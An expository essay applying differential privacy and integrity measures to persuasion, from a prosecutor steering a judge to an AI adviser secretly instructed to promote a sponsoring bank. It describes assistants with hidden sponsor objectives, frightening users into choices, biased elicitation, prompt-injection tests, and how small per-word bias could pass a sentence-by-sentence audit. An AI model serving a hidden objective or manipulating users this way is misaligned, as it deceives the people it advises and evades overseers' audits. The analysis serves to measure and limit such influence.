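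In *Information Design for Differential Privacy*, Schmutte and Yoder (2022) show that this requirement is equivalent to the odds bound. They express the bound in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. No report can change the log-odds between two neighbouring inputs by more than epsilon.

The judge starts with odds of 3 to 7 that a defendant is guilty, and convicts only at 1 to 1 or higher. To lead to a conviction, a report must multiply her odds by at least 7/3. If epsilon is below ln(7/3), or about 0.85, no report can do that, so she acquits everyone however the prosecutor designs his investigation. In general, no report can change a person's decision if her log-odds are more than epsilon away from the threshold for changing it.

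For larger values of epsilon, we can work out the prosecutor's best rule from the fact that her posteriors average to 30%. When she convicts, he wants her probability of guilt to be exactly 50%, since any more would be wasted. Let q be her probability of guilt when she acquits, and c the share of defendants she convicts. Then 0.5c + q(1 − c) = 0.3, so

c = (0.3 − q)/(0.5 − q)

*Differentially Private Bayesian Persuasion* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the general version of this formula for a sender who must protect privacy and wants to serve his own interests.

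The lower q is, the more defendants she convicts, so without a limit the prosecutor sets q to 0 and gets his 60%. Differential privacy prevents a report from dividing her odds by more than e^ε. At ε = ln(7/3), her odds can fall no lower than 9 to 49, which makes q 15.5% and c 42%. At ε = ln 3, they can fall to 1 to 7, which makes q 12.5% and c 0.175/0.375, or about 47%. The prosecutor gets this 47% by reporting "guilty" for seven in nine of the guilty and one in three of the innocent.

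| Epsilon | Largest share of defendants she convicts |
|---|---|
| below 0.847 | 0% |
| 0.85 | 42% |
| ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 47% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 5 | 59.8% |
| no limit | 60% |

The limit gives complete protection up to a point and then fails abruptly. Above that point it only makes the judge less certain about the people she acquits, so the prosecutor can win fewer doubtful convictions. A court that wants to prevent this kind of steering therefore needs to know roughly what the judge believes and how sure she must be to convict.

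A more demanding judge is harder to steer, even without a privacy rule. If she convicts only when she is at least 90% sure, the prosecutor can win convictions against at most a third of defendants, because 0.3/0.9 is 1/3. To get a conviction, a report would have to multiply her odds that the defendant is guilty by 21, so any epsilon below 3.04 would prevent all convictions.

### A small allowance for exceptions

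A positive delta, the small allowance for exceptions to the epsilon limit, can undo the protection for someone close to changing her mind. Pan and colleagues give the example of a website that wants to sell advertising space. An advertiser will buy it if he thinks there is at least a 50% chance that a user is the kind of customer he wants. At first he puts the chance at just under 47.5%.

Without privacy rules, the website can persuade him to buy about 95% of the time. At epsilon = 0.1 and delta = 0, it can never persuade him, because his log-odds start slightly more than 0.1 from the threshold. But with a delta of 0.01, it can persuade him just over half the time, even if epsilon is reduced to 0.095. This small delta has a large effect because the original limit was only just strict enough to prevent the sale.

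The same allowance matters much less for the judge, whose prior is further from her threshold. With epsilon = 0.1 and delta = 0.01, the prosecutor can get her to convict only 1.1% of defendants. But Pan and colleagues prove that for every threshold there is some prior at which a positive delta makes a large difference. For any epsilon between 0.01 and 1 and any positive delta up to 0.01, they can find a prior at which allowing that delta raises the sender's success rate from zero to at least 25%.

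### The cost in honest evidence

The limit also blocks evidence that the judge should see. At epsilon = 0.5, a prosecutor with a DNA test that never fails could not report its result clearly enough to convict any guilty person. The judge would acquit everyone and be right 70% of the time, the same as without the test.

Schmutte and Yoder study a publisher who wants readers to make good decisions. They prove that there is always a best rule that moves the reader's beliefs to the extreme points of the permitted range. For the judge at epsilon = ln 3, these are a 12.5% and a 56% chance of guilt. The corresponding rule is randomised response, which reports the truth three times in four:

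| Investigation | Guilty defendants she convicts | Innocent defendants she convicts | Her verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Prosecutor's rule without a limit | 100% | 43% | 70% |
| Prosecutor's rule at epsilon = ln 3 | 78% | 33% | 70% |
| Most helpful rule at epsilon = ln 3 | 75% | 25% | 75% |

Without a limit, the judge convicts 60% of defendants under the prosecutor's rule and 30% if he tells her everything. At epsilon = ln 3, the figures are 47% and 40%. The limit narrows the gap between a manipulative investigator and a helpful one, largely by making the helpful one worse. With the limit, an innocent defendant is better off than under the prosecutor's unlimited rule but much worse off than under full disclosure.

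For larger databases, publishers can sometimes release more useful results at the same epsilon. Schmutte and Yoder describe a school district that wants to predict how many children will enrol. An agency publishes the number of young children in 100 households at epsilon = 1, and each household has at most two. If the agency adds two-sided geometric noise to the total, the district's expected squared error is 5.09. The best rule reduces this to 3.78 by letting the published result depend on the whole database, not only the total. If the agency instead publishes the number of households with young children, geometric noise is best for any decision in which higher counts call for higher actions, such as buying more buses, provided that the district has no reason to distinguish between households beforehand. This extends a result by Ghosh and colleagues.

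### What the limit has to cover

Schmutte and Yoder point out that a publisher must choose his rule before he sees the data. Suppose the prosecutor already knows whether the defendant is guilty, and picks the rule "always report guilty" for guilty defendants and "always report innocent" for innocent ones. Each rule satisfies differential privacy at epsilon = 0, because its output never changes. But a judge who knows how the prosecutor picks learns the truth from his choice. So the limit must apply to the whole procedure, including the choice of rule.

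It also has to cover results that the prosecutor keeps to himself. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) considers a sender who runs experiments in private and then decides which outcomes to reveal. The receiver doesn't see how many experiments he ran, but she knows he may be selective. The paper identifies a condition under which the sender can still do as well as if he had committed to a rule. If the prosecutor runs twenty tests, each with its own epsilon of 0.1, and chooses which results to show, the composition rule guarantees only that the total epsilon is at most 2. That is well above 0.85 and would allow up to 55% of defendants to be convicted.

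The limit for guilt is also an epsilon of 2 if the report satisfies differential privacy at epsilon = 0.1 for each of twenty witness statements and the defendant's guilt could alter all twenty. As with the ten relatives, a limit on each record gives weaker protection to a fact that affects them all.

### A judge who does not follow Bayes' rule

Kamenica (2019) describes Bayesian persuasion as a theory of people who understand how information is generated and respond to it using Bayes' rule. The prosecutor's 60% conviction rate depends on this assumption, and so does the protection a small epsilon gives the judge.

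*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) mentions two extremes. A stubborn judge never changes her beliefs, so the prosecutor can't persuade her. A gullible judge adopts whatever belief a report suggests, without considering how likely that report was if the defendant were guilty or innocent. If the prosecutor tells her that every defendant is guilty, she will convict them all. His report is the same for the guilty and the innocent, so it leaks nothing, satisfies noninterference and has an epsilon of 0. Limiting the information in his reports therefore doesn't protect her, because she believes them even when they contain no information.

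Most people are somewhere in between. De Clippel and Zhang discuss a rule proposed by the economist David Grether, which uses one number, α, for the weight a person gives to her prior and another, β, for the weight she gives to new evidence:

log-odds afterwards = α · (log-odds beforehand) + β · ln( P(report, given guilty) / P(report, given innocent) )

Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1. The judge's log-odds start at −0.85 and have to reach 0 before she convicts. Differential privacy limits the logarithm on the right to epsilon, so no report can make her convict if epsilon is below 0.85 · α/β.

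If α is less than 1, the judge pays too little attention to how common guilt is, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, even a meaningless report raises her estimate of the probability of guilt from 30% to 40%. The prosecutor can then win convictions once epsilon reaches 0.42. At epsilon = 0.5, where a Bayesian judge would acquit everyone, he can get this judge to convict 49% of defendants. If she instead gives the prior its full weight but the evidence only half, he needs an epsilon of at least 1.69.

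A judge may also count the same evidence more than once. Suppose the prosecutor presents one report as three separate findings, and the judge treats them as independent. Repeating a report is post-processing, so it doesn't increase epsilon, but she updates on it three times. At epsilon = 0.3, the three updates together can multiply her odds by e^0.9, or about 2.5, which is enough for a conviction.

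The order of the evidence can matter too. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) shows that a sender gains nothing by releasing information in stages to a Bayesian receiver, but often gains if the receiver makes systematic mistakes.

These mistakes don't all favour the sender. According to *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026), early experiments found that people move their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough, which would make the judge harder to persuade. Other experiments found base-rate neglect, which has the opposite effect for the judge. De Clippel and Zhang prove that, for a broad class of updating rules, no rule is better for the sender than another in every situation, so Bayes' rule is neither always the safest for a receiver nor always the riskiest. To guarantee that a given epsilon protects real people, we would need to know how they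 update their beliefs.

*Rationality-Robust Information Design* (2022) considers receivers who update correctly but sometimes choose the worse action, especially when the two options seem almost equally good. A judge like this has no sharp threshold for convicting. Differential privacy still limits how far her beliefs can move, but it can't guarantee that she never convicts, because she might convict by mistake even without a report.

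Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested the theory in a laboratory. One treatment reproduced the prosecutor's problem. In others, senders could revise their rule with some probability after learning the truth, and receivers saw the original rule but not any revision. As the theory predicts, receivers responded more strongly to information from the original rule when the sender was less likely to be able to change it. But some senders who could commit themselves behaved as if they could revise the rule freely. When senders had full commitment and could send any message they liked, they conveyed less information than the theory predicts.

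The judge may not know the prosecutor's rule. *Strategic Interpretations*, by Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen, studies senders who can influence how a receiver understands their messages, and de Clippel and Zhang report that this sometimes lets the sender persuade the receiver completely. A publicly enforced limit would help a careful judge because she could rely on it without knowing the rule. If she knows that the court enforces an epsilon of 0.5 for the whole procedure, she can work out that no report justifies a conviction, whatever the prosecutor says it means.

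## An AI adviser with a hidden objective

In the previous section, the prosecutor's reports could reveal only a limited amount about guilt. This limit protected a judge who followed Bayes' rule, but not one who believed whatever she was told. A court could instead limit how much the reports depend on the verdict the prosecutor wants. The same kind of limit could apply to an AI adviser.

Suppose a man asks an AI assistant what to do with his savings. He can open an account at Alder Bank, open one at Birch Bank or leave the money where it is. One of the banks has paid the company that runs the assistant, and the company has instructed the assistant to promote that bank. The secret input is the objective the assistant serves. His question, his finances and the interest rates stay the same, and the output is what he does:

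| Secret: the objective | Output: opens Alder | Output: opens Birch | Output: leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Alder | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Promote Birch | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

This is a channel like the earlier ones, although part of it is his own thinking. Noninterference would require the two rows to be identical. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* contains a promise of this kind: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." The promise covers the answers but not the ads beside them, which are there to influence the reader's choice.

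Without such a separation, ads can affect answers. As Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, researchers gave 12 AI models 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%.

### Contamination

The man wants advice that doesn't depend on who the sponsor is. He isn't trying to uncover a secret, and learning the sponsor's identity would do him no harm. Security researchers call the property he wants integrity, and one version of it is noninterference with untrusted inputs in place of secret ones and trusted outputs in place of public ones. Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld give the example of an aircraft in *Unifying Facets of Information Integrity*. Data from the passengers' entertainment system must not affect the autopilot, though the autopilot may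 send the arrival time to the passengers' screens.

Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, use this symmetry to turn a measure of leakage into a measure of corruption. They define contamination as how much a user who knows the trusted inputs can learn about the untrusted ones from the trusted outputs:

contamination = I(untrusted input; trusted output, given the trusted input)

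The letter I stands for the Shannon leak, averaged over runs. In the savings example, the objective is the untrusted input, the question and the facts are the trusted input, and the man's decision is the trusted output. If the two sponsors are equally likely, the contamination is about 0.033 bits.

The trusted input matters because it can hide or reveal the untrusted one. Clarkson and Schneider consider a program that publishes whether a random trusted bit and a random untrusted bit differ. The result reveals the untrusted bit only when combined with the trusted bit, as in the earlier case of two outputs that reveal a secret only together. A user knows the trusted bit, so she can work out the untrusted one, and the contamination is 1 bit.

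*Calculating Quantitative Integrity and Security for Imperative Programs*, by Chothia, Novakovic and Singh, applies the measure to Libor, an interest rate calculated by averaging several banks' estimates. Some of the banks sent false estimates to rig it. Contamination here measures how much control a dishonest bank has over the published rate. The paper also explains why the definition holds the trusted input fixed. Suppose the bank with the better interest rate always buys the sponsorship, and the assistant ignores sponsors and recommends the better rate. Its advice always matches the sponsor's wishes, but the sponsor has no effect on it.

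Contamination is correctly zero in this case, but it would also be zero if the assistant ignored the rates and obeyed the sponsor. Anyone who knows the rates already knows the sponsor, so the advice adds no information about the sponsor. This is the weakness of measuring leakage at a single prior. To find out whether the assistant obeys its sponsor, we have to ask what it would recommend if the bank with the worse rate had paid, even if that never happens.

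### An influence bound

Differential privacy makes comparisons of this kind. *Persuasive Privacy* (2026) describes its many variants as ways of measuring how the distribution of a program's output changes when the input is changed counterfactually. Nothing in that idea requires the input to be somebody's record. We can therefore adapt the definition by treating any two possible objectives, o and o′, as neighbours. For every question and set of facts f, and every set S of messages, the assistant must satisfy

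P(message in S, given o and f) ≤ e^ε · P(message in S, given o′ and f)

This is an adaptation, not an established standard for AI systems, but its consequences follow from proofs we have already seen. What the man concludes depends on the message, on what he knew before and on his mood. If the objective can reach him only through the message, his conclusion is a form of post-processing. So for every set T of conclusions,

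P(conclusion in T, given o and f) ≤ e^ε · P(conclusion in T, given o′ and f)

This is a bound on influence, and its proof doesn't depend on how people reason. It covers someone who follows Bayes' rule, someone who neglects base rates and someone who believes everything he reads. If the probability of each report had been the same whichever verdict the prosecutor wanted, his wishes could not have affected even the gullible judge's verdicts, though those verdicts might still have been wrong.

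The bound limits how common a conclusion can become when the objective changes:

| Share who reach it under one objective | Epsilon = 0.1 | Epsilon = 1 | Epsilon = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | at most 0.011% | at most 0.027% | at most 1.0% |
| 10% | at most 11.1% | at most 27.2% | at most 99.1% |
| 50% | at most 54.8% | at most 81.6% | at most 99.5% |

For rare conclusions, the share of people who reach them can grow by a factor of at most e^ε. For common ones, the tighter limit comes from the share who don't reach them, which can shrink by a factor of at most e^ε.

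A similar limit applies to what anyone gains or loses from the man's choice. Let u(c) be a payoff that is never negative and depends only on his choice c. Then

sum over c of P(c, given o and f) · u(c) ≤ e^ε · ( sum over c of P(c, given o′ and f) · u(c) )

The payoff can be a bank's commission or the money the man loses by choosing badly. At epsilon = 0.1, a change of sponsor can raise his expected loss by at most 10.5%.

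An experiment can refute a claimed bound but can't establish one. With "ad" and "no ad" as neighbours, if each of Shryock's 12 models had satisfied the bound at epsilon = 0.3 in every case, the ad could have raised the overall share by a factor of at most 1.35. The observed factor was 1.36, so, ignoring sampling error, epsilon must be at least 0.31 for some model and case. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, found a larger effect on people. Their rate of choosing sponsored books rose from 26.8% to 61.2% when the assistant tried to persuade them, which implies an epsilon of at least 0.83.

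Other questions may produce larger or smaller effects. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user can defeat sponsored recommendations in twelve models with a request of about thirty tokens. A low ratio for users who make that request would be little evidence of a low ratio for other users.

Limiting the messages avoids having to test every belief and every kind of person. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, so engineers with access to these probabilities can compare them directly under two objectives. If the model always picks the most likely word, its output is deterministic, and no finite epsilon holds unless both objectives produce identical messages.

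A limit on messages can also be too strict. If the assistant ends its answer with "Alder Bank sponsored this advice", the message reveals the objective with certainty, which no finite epsilon allows. But the sentence might make the man more careful and bring the two rows of his choices closer together. To permit honest disclosure, the limit would have to apply to his conclusions, which would require studying how people react.

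### Why a sponsor would have little to gain

Economists already use the bound on payoffs in mechanism design, where they look for rules that lead to good decisions even though the people who supply the information have their own interests. In *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, McSherry and Talwar (2007) observed that a differentially private rule gives each participant little effect on the outcome, and so little reason to lie.

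Suppose a town asks residents what they need and then chooses a site for a new clinic using a program that satisfies epsilon-differential privacy. One resident's payoff is between 0 and 1, depending on the site. If she can expect a payoff of L by lying, she can expect at least L/e^ε by telling the truth. Lying therefore gains her at most

L · (1 − e^(−ε)) ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) ≤ ε

At epsilon = 0.1, a resident can gain at most 0.095 by misreporting, whatever the other residents report and whichever site she prefers. *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014), a set of lecture notes, calls a rule approximately truthful if no participant can gain more than epsilon by misreporting. McSherry and Talwar point out that the protection extends to coalitions. If five residents lie together, the factor is e^(5ε), so at epsilon = 0.1 each can gain at most 0.39.

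A weakness of this argument is that a resident whose report hardly affects the outcome also loses little by lying, so the rule gives her no strong reason to be honest.

The same calculation shows what a sponsorship is worth. Suppose Alder earns 50 for each new account. In the first table, it expects 20 from each user when the assistant promotes Birch and 30 when it promotes Alder, so it would pay up to 10 per user for the promotion. If epsilon were 0.1, promoting Alder could raise the 20 to at most 22.1, so Alder would pay at most 2.1. The lower epsilon makes influence less profitable, but an assistant with a hundred million users could still sell it for up to 210 million.

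*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) applies related mathematics to someone who pretends to be a different kind of person to get better incentives from a regulator. Its bound on the gain from pretending depends on the distance between the regulator's offers to the two kinds of person. The potential for manipulation can grow with the number of interactions, but at most linearly.

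### A target belief drawn at random

Min-capacity has a meaning for influence too. Clarkson and Schneider suggest that the largest possible contamination should be the highest rate at which an attacker can contaminate the user, but they leave investigating this to future work. Min-capacity has a simpler interpretation, which follows from the table.

Suppose there are m possible conclusions. Someone draws one of them at random, each with probability 1/m, and tries to make the user reach it. If he can't control the objective, he succeeds with probability 1/m, because each row of the table adds up to 1. If he can, he picks the objective with the largest entry in the target's column. His chance of success is then

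(1/m) · (sum, over all conclusions, of the largest entry in that conclusion's column)

If someone has a random target, controlling the objective multiplies his chance of success by the sum of the column maxima. Min-capacity is the base-2 logarithm of that factor. In the savings example, the column maxima add up to 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.2, so controlling the objective raises his chance from a third to 40%, and the min-capacity is 0.26 bits.

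The same factor limits how well an outsider can identify the sponsor from the man's choice, because the same table gives both contamination (the sponsor's effect on the choice) and leakage (what the choice reveals about the sponsor). If the two sponsors are equally likely, seeing the choice raises her chance of naming the right one from 50% to 60%.

Few manipulators draw their targets at random, however. Suppose an assistant could lead people to believe that a lethal mixture of household chemicals is safe to breathe. Under one objective, 1 user in 10,000 comes to believe this, and under another, 1 in 100:

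| Secret: the objective | Output: believes it is safe | Output: does not |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Harmful | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The column maxima add up to 1.0099, so the min-capacity is only 0.014 bits. If the target is drawn at random from the two columns, controlling the objective raises the chance of success from 50% to 50.5%. But someone who wants users to believe the mixture is safe can make that belief a hundred times as common, raising the number who hold it from 100 to 10,000 in a million. Epsilon is therefore ln 100, or about 4.6.

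Min-capacity averages over possible targets, while epsilon describes the target for which controlling the objective helps most. The average is the wrong measure for a dangerous belief, as it was for the customer whose secret a program published on one run in a million.

### Which inputs may make a difference

An assistant should give different answers to a child and to a pharmacist, and its operator may legitimately instruct it to obey the law. Treating every pair of objectives as neighbours would also limit the effect of such legitimate instructions. Someone therefore has to list which changes of objective must make little difference to the advice, much as a publisher who uses Blowfish privacy lists which values must be hard to tell apart.

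Recent work on AI agents, assistants that can use tools and take actions, divides the inputs in different ways. *AgentSecBench* (2026) treats the operator's system policy and the user's request as trusted, and retrieved documents, web pages and tool output as untrusted. This suits a test of whether an outsider can hijack an agent by planting instructions in a web page. But an operator can put a sponsor's instruction in the system policy, and a test that treats that policy as trusted would not count the sponsor's influence as a fault.

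*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) comes closer to the savings example with a requirement called judgment integrity. All of an agent's reasoning decisions must derive from objectives aligned with the user's, and adversarial material in untrusted data should not sway them, for example when the agent reviews a scientific paper. The formal condition concerns changes to the input that are irrelevant to the task, so it too depends on first deciding what is relevant.

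That decision can be difficult even for ordinary facts about a user. In *As chatbots serve ads*, Yashee interviewed Ryan Liu, a Princeton researcher who studied how chatbots handle conflicts between sponsors and users. In one setting, Google's Gemini 3 Pro recommended an expensive sponsored product 74% of the time to users whose requests suggested a high income and 27% of the time to users who seemed to have a low income. If income should not affect the recommendation, these rates imply an epsilon of at least 1.03. But an adviser who suggests cheaper products to people with little money may be advising them well. If we hold income fixed, we can't measure the sponsor's influence by comparing the two rates. We would have to change the sponsor within each income group and see how the recommendations change.

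A sponsor's instructions can also depend on such facts. Chothia and colleagues note that secrecy and integrity are not symmetric here. An attacker trying to learn a secret doesn't know it in advance, but one attacking integrity may know the trusted inputs and tailor his own to them. For example, a lender could pay to be promoted only when a user mentions debts. An influence bound therefore has to hold for every question and every set of facts, not just on average over users.

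Even with an agreed list, zero influence may be unachievable. *GIF* (2026) argues that noninterference is too strict for agents built on language models, because any token may weakly affect any later one. It proposes measuring how much information about a particular part of the input reaches a particular output, so that a company can intervene when the flow is large. This could show which sentence of a system policy influenced a recommendation. However, the measure is local and describes individual calls to a model.

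### A whole conversation

Small differences in the probability of each word add up over a conversation. Suppose a change of objective can alter the probability of each word by a factor of at most e^0.01, or about 1%. By the composition rule, a 500-word answer then has an epsilon of at most 5, so its probability can change by a factor of at most about 148. A conversation with 20 such answers has an epsilon of at most 100, a bound so loose that it rules out practically nothing.

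These sums describe the most extreme sequence of words. For a more typical case, suppose the assistant chooses each word from two options, one slightly kinder to Alder. It picks the kinder word 50.25% of the time when it promotes Alder and 49.75% of the time when it promotes Birch. One answer then contains an average of about 251 kinder words in the first case and 249 in the second, but chance typically moves the count by about 11 either way. Switching the assistant from promoting Birch to promoting Alder can change any reader's probability of reaching a given conclusion by at most about 9 percentage points.

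Over the 10,000-word conversation, the expected number of words that favour Alder is 5,025 under one objective and 4,975 under the other, with a standard deviation of about 50. A man who chooses Alder whenever more than half of the words favour it will choose it about 69% of the time under the first objective and 31% under the second. No single word would have revealed the sponsor. An auditor who checks words or sentences one at a time could therefore approve an assistant that has a large effect over a month of use.

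In other cases, the sum overstates the total because a later message repeats what an earlier one did. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a user runs a program twice on the same untrusted input. She learns the input's last bit from the first run and its last two bits from the second, so the total contamination is 2 bits instead of 3.

An assistant can influence a user's choice through its questions as well as its answers. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this with simulated shoppers. Across 40 cases, a language model choosing on the shopper's behalf picked the sponsored product 40% of the time after neutral questions and 70% of the time after a question designed to favour the sponsor. Compared with the neutral questions, the targeted one left the shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. A version that only mildly favoured the sponsor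 changed no choices, and real shoppers may react differently.

An analyst who held the shoppers' replies fixed as part of their request could miss this effect, because the sponsor's interest had already influenced what they were asked. She should hold fixed only the facts that exist before the conversation starts, since everything after that, including the user's own words, may reflect the sponsor's influence.

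### The assistant that manipulates everyone

An assistant can satisfy an influence bound at epsilon = 0 and still manipulate its users. Suppose both banks pay the company, and the assistant frightens users into opening accounts. Whichever bank is listed as the main sponsor, 45% of users choose Alder, 45% choose Birch and 10% leave their money where it is. Changing the objective therefore has no effect on the distribution of choices, so epsilon is 0. But with honest advice, 60% might have left their money where it was.

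Birgisson and colleagues credit Andrei Sabelfeld and Andrew Myers with the observation that a system can damage integrity without any outside interaction, by computing the wrong result. Clarkson and Schneider's second measure, program suppression, is the amount of information about the correct output that gets lost. A program that adds random noise to a trusted number suppresses information but causes no contamination, because it has no untrusted input. To use this measure on an adviser, we would need a specification of correct advice.

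*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour. An influence bound covers only the part of that change that depends on the objective, and does not cover the use of the techniques.

A trusted adviser can supply the missing comparison:

| Adviser | Output: opens Alder | Output: opens Birch | Output: leaves it |
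|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted adviser | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Promote Alder | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Promote Birch | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The two sponsored rows differ from each other by a factor of at most 5/3, which gives an epsilon of 0.51. Comparing them with the trusted row raises the maximum factor to 6 and epsilon to 1.79.

### Near access-freeness

Researchers have worked out this kind of comparison in most detail for copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to limit the chance that a model reproduces a copyrighted work from its training data. They compare the model with a "safe" model trained without access to that work. A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every copyrighted work, no output is more than 2^k times as likely as it is under the safe model. Adding up outputs gives, for any event E,

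P(E, under the model) ≤ 2^k · P(E, under the safe model)

If the safe model would reproduce a poem by accident once in a trillion times and k is 10, the actual model reproduces it at most about once in a billion times. If the user pastes the poem into the prompt and asks for a copy, both models will produce one, and this doesn't violate the definition.

Vyas and colleagues also compare their definition with differential privacy. Near access-freeness limits only what a model produces, so a model could store its whole training set as long as it didn't reproduce the protected works. Likewise, an adviser could know who its sponsor is, provided that knowledge hardly affected its messages.

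The limit is one-sided because failing to reproduce a poem harms nobody. A one-sided limit on advice can leave a serious gap. If the assistant could make each outcome up to 3 times as likely as it is under the trusted adviser, 60% of users could open an Alder account and 40% a Birch account, with nobody leaving the money alone. If the factor of 3 applied in both directions, at least 20% would still leave it alone.

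To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues split the training data so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives every output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. For any given work, one of the two models was not trained on it and can serve as the safe model. If the two sponsored rows in the table listed the probabilities of recommendations, the smaller values would be 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. These add up to 0.8, so rescaling gives 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. No recommendation is then more than 1.25 times as likely as under either sponsor. The method weakens a bias that only one of the two assistants has, but the pressure to open some account remains because both assistants exert it.

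*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) shows that near access-freeness can fail to prevent copying. Suppose one of the two models recites a work whenever a user describes the work's ideas. The other could respond with almost anything, and has a minuscule probability of producing the same work. The work is the only output that both models can produce, so the combined model recites it every time. For that prompt, k is so large that the guarantee gives no protection.

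A small fixed k doesn't solve the problem because, as with the long conversation, the guarantee covers one prompt at a time. For any positive k, Cohen constructs models that satisfy the guarantee but almost always let a user recover the entire training set by asking enough questions.

Cohen also reviews earlier criticism. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann objected that the definition gets the law wrong, since someone who copies a work can't defend himself by saying he would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. A misled user could likewise object to a comparison with an adviser who might have misled him anyway. Other critics doubted that anyone could remove every copy and imitation of a work from the enormous datasets that large models need.

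Cohen's replacement covers everything a user does with the model. It compares the user's final product with what the same user would have produced in a "clean room", with a model trained without the work or anything derived from it. It requires that a user who would be unlikely to copy in the clean room is also unlikely to copy in reality. Cohen proves that differentially private training meets this requirement if no more than one item in the training data derives from any copyrighted work. The real risk of copying is then at most roughly the clean-room risk multiplied by e^ε and by the number of copyrighted works involved. With ε = 1 and 1,000 works, a clean-room risk of one in a billion becomes a real risk of at most about 2.7 in a million.

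### Choosing the baseline

Several proposals from 2026 also use a baseline. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) describes an AI adviser whose vendor limits how far an organisation's prompts can move it from its default behaviour. The limit is set in terms of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probabilities. A limit on the model's outputs also applies to the actions that follow, by a result similar to post-processing.

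Because this measure is an average, it allows large changes in rare beliefs. Making the belief about the lethal mixture a hundred times as common uses only 0.05 bits. Vyas and colleagues also offer an average version of their definition, but to limit the probability of a particular event, they have to assume that the logarithm of the ratio is rarely far from its average.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same safeguards but never obeys instructions hidden in untrusted content. The agent is relatively secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent. Any flaw in the plan therefore counts as acceptable, because both agents share it. Dongol uses a proof assistant to prove that an agent is relatively secure on finite runs if it permanently gives up its vulnerable tools the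 first time it reads untrusted content. The theorem assumes, among other things, that each injected instruction triggers only one action.

If the hidden objective comes from a sponsor's instruction, the obvious baseline is the same assistant without that instruction. Engineers can ask both versions the same questions and compare the probabilities of their answers. This doesn't work if the model acquired the objective in training, because both versions would have the bias. *f-INE* (2025) uses the mathematics of differential privacy to define how much a chosen part of the training data influences a model, for one given dataset instead of the worst possible one. That would help if someone suspected which data had caused the bias. Otherwise, engineers would need to compare the model with an adviser from elsewhere, and the bound would be meaningful only to the extent that people trusted that adviser.

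## Experiments on how far AI systems change people's beliefs

Engineers can read a language model's probabilities directly, but not a person's, so researchers run experiments to measure how an AI system influences people. They randomly assign people to talk either to an AI system that tries to persuade them or to one that doesn't, and compare what the two groups believe or do afterward. Because the assignment is random, any difference too large to be chance must come from the conversations.

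*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. People in the treatment group then talked for an average of nine minutes to a model instructed to argue for the statement, and rated their agreement again. Their average rating was about 9 points higher than that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

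Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked better than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible (10.6 points against 8.3). Giving it information about the participant added less than half a point.

### AI against expert persuaders

These figures don't show whether a skilled person could have done as well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. Participants were not told whether they were typing to a person or a machine. The expert debaters included four world champions. The debaters had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic.

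| Persuader | Average rating above the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap, but the AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed.

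In the last experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for that charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and one with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the change in attitudes faded. Among participants who replied to a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to tell apart from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new £1 decision about four and a half months later.

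### Whether the claims were true

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The language model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

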